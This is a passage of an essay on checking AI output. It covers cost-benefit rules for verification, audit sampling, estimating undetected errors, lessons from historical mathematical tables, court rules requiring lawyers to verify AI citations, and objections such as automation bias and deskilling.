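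In the main experiment of *When Should I Trust This?*, arbitrary confidence labels affected people's judgement of chatbot answers as much as the answers' correctness did. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one answer, and some answers carried a label of high or low confidence that was unrelated to whether they were correct. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. The averages for answers labelled high-confidence and low-confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62. A label that tracked accuracy would be more useful, but users would need evidence that it did.

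Forcing people to stop and think has a mixed record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than people who were asked no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their judgements were less accurate. There is better evidence for more concrete instructions, such as opening the source and finding the passage.

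### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that the check would catch the error, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a cook asks a model to convert a pancake recipe from cups to grams. The chance of an error is 3 per cent, an error would spoil a £2 batch, and a second look would catch 90 per cent of errors. Checking would therefore save about 5 pence on average. If the check takes two minutes and the cook values an hour at £12, it costs 40 pence, so it isn't worth doing.

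Suppose a lawyer has used a model to draft a brief with 20 citations. Looking each one up takes five minutes, so checking them all takes 100 minutes and costs $500 at $300 an hour. The chance that at least one citation is false is 5 per cent, and looking them up would catch 95 per cent of such errors. If a false citation could lose the client a claim worth $100,000, the check is worth $4,750 and the lawyer should make it.

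The same check is worth less if the lawyer counts only their own loss. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over authorities that AI had invented. Against a $3,000 penalty, the check is worth only about $140. The Equitable Society was in a similar position with the Northampton table, whose errors cost the Treasury money but gave the insurer a safety margin. People who would not bear the loss check too little, which is a good argument for a duty to verify.

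Users rarely know p, but they can work out how large it must be for a check to be worth its cost. The lawyer's check is worth it if the chance of a false citation exceeds 500 ÷ (0.95 × 100,000), or about 0.5 per cent. The cook's is worth it only above 22 per cent. Most people can tell whether a model's error rate is above or below those limits, even if they can't estimate the rate itself.

The rule also shows when to stop checking. After the lawyer's check, the remaining chance of a false citation is about 0.26 per cent. A second check at the same price that caught half of the remaining errors would be worth about $130, which is less than its price. Checking every look-up in Taylor's tables would have been even less worthwhile, because at one error in 34,000 entries and one minute per entry, a user would have worked for about 570 hours to find one mistake.

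### How much does a clean sample prove?

An institution with thousands of outputs can check a random sample. If 1 per cent of all outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but it does not show that the rate is zero. A set of 100,000 outputs could still contain about a thousand errors. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean checks. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

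This calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 80 per cent, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is 1.25 per cent. If they catch 40 per cent, as the people who relied on AI explanations did, the limit is 2.5 per cent.

The sample must also cover every part of the work. Babbage's table had about 450 last-figure errors among its final 8,000 entries, where the proofreaders had no better table to check against. A random sample of 300 from all 108,000 entries would contain about one of these errors on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. A sample of 300 from the final 8,000 would contain about 17. An institution should therefore take a separate sample from each part of the work that was done differently, for example in another language or with a new version of the model.

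Small audits are common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on people working with AI, and checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. Even if a check of 30 papers found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. They call their checks a sanity check and recommend larger, independent audits.

### How many errors did nobody find?

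Suppose Ann and Ben read the same long report separately. Ann finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 of these are the same, so together they have found 36. Ben caught 18 of Ann's 30, or 60 per cent. If he catches 60 per cent of errors in general, his 24 must be 60 per cent of the total, which makes 40 errors in all and four that nobody has found. In general, if the readers find a and b errors and have m in common, the estimate of the total is

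a × b / m.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, and the mathematician George Pólya applied the method to proofreading in 1976. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If Ann and Ben had shared 15 errors instead of 18, the estimated total would be 48, with nine of them not yet found.

The estimate is too low if the readers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the report contains 20 more errors copied from a source that both Ann and Ben trust. They would still estimate 40 errors in all, but 24 would remain unfound. Babbage's readers had this problem whenever the books they compared all repeated Vlacq's mistakes. The estimate can also be too high. If Ann looks mainly for wrong figures and Ben for wrong names, they will find few of the same errors, even if between them they have found nearly all of them.

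For AI output, a person and a model can be the two readers, as long as neither sees the other's list before finishing their own. Two models are a poorer choice because their errors are correlated.

### What institutions can borrow from the table-makers

John Newton did not tell his readers that he had copied Vlacq, so they could not know. Recording where each result came from avoids this problem. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' system recorded a decision on each paper they reviewed, the reason for it, and whether they had read the body of the paper. Someone who doubts a decision can therefore see what it was based on.

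Maskelyne's comparer recalculated some values by a separate method. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent built on a different family of models review random samples of the work, and it mostly agreed. They acknowledge that the two families may make similar errors. A short program that recalculated each result from the figures in the paper would be less likely to make the same errors.

Babbage counted the errors that his readers found but could not know how many they missed. An institution can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss, much as a user can plant known clauses to test a search of contracts. Irons and colleagues planted errors to study their participants, and a company could do the same with its own reviewers. Someone must list the planted errors and remove them all afterwards, or the test will add errors to the work.

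Public registers of errors are harder to keep for AI answers, because most of those answers are private. Kelley and colleagues mention public databases of AI incidents, which show what kinds of failure occur, but nobody can look up a private answer in them. A firm whose staff ask similar questions could keep its own register, recording each question, the model's version, the wrong answer and the correction.

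Vega and Sang rewarded readers who reported errors in their tables. In 2023, OpenAI launched a similar scheme that paid outsiders to report security flaws, but it excluded wrong answers from the model. A firm could easily include wrong answers in its own reward scheme. It should also reward staff who report their own mistakes, since they know best which answers they used.

The last step is to tell everyone who has built on a faulty result. This is easy only when one organisation owns everything affected, as OpenAI did with its withdrawn papers. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis reruns on a schedule, so its online results can be corrected, but the correction won't reach someone who has already quoted the old figure in a report. To notify that person, an institution needs a list of who received each result, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct later.

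### Duties to verify

Courts have gone furthest in making verification compulsory. *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, June 2026) reported a new rule in Florida. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a stricter-sounding rule from Connecticut's state judges. It requires lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threatens penalties that could end a case. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, November 2026) reported that this US federal appeals court had made human review mandatory for every filing that uses AI, and called the move unprecedented.

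The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a guideline on diligence and verifying AI-assisted work. The Association's House of Delegates approved them on 31 October. Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and health care increasingly make the user responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated answers.

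A lawyer can review a brief carefully and still miss that a cited case does not exist, because an invented case can look plausible on the page. Looking the case up would show this in a minute. Connecticut's requirement of independent verification is therefore more useful than a general requirement that a person review the document, unless that review includes looking things up.

The person responsible for an output also needs time to check it. In the Delaware case, the judge found that a third lawyer, the local counsel, had also broken the rules of conduct. The local counsel had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, but was not given the $3,000 sanction.

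### Objections to more checking

Checking can use up the time that AI saves. Under the cost rule, most low-stakes outputs need no check, and good supporting material makes other checks faster. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with retrieved paragraphs took 28 per cent less time than people with the whole article and were about as accurate, although they did somewhat worse on answers that drew on several parts of the text. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it, people can do the work themselves and have the model look for mistakes in it.

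People also stop checking after a long run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

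Checking less after a run of correct outputs is partly reasonable, because a good record is evidence of reliability. But ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence, compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent. Longer records justify more trust if somebody was checking the answers and the new questions resemble the old ones. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 a day will come across an error about once a month. Planting one error a day would give the reviewer a reason to keep looking.

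People who rely on AI may also lose skill. The trade magazine Medical Economics mentions evidence that endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies became less proficient themselves. Having people work out some cases before they see the AI's answer keeps them in practice and gives the institution an independent second opinion.

Finally, human review can make results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 420 papers and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down, found that combining the two helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

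People who saw three retrieved paragraphs caught about 81 per cent of the wrong answers but rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones. Suppose they replaced every answer they rejected, always correcting the wrong ones and always spoiling the right ones. Their review would then correct more answers than it spoiled only if the model were wrong more than about 16 per cent of the time. If it were wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would correct about 16 of every 1,000 answers and spoil about 155.

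This is a strong argument against letting reviewers overwrite answers on instinct, but a much weaker one against checking. Flagging a correct answer for a closer look wastes some time but does not make it wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, such checks exposed errors in the specialists' own solutions. The argument also does not apply to looking up a citation, because the result does not depend on whether the person or the model has better judgement.

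Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having a person review all of the AI's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers did better when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.
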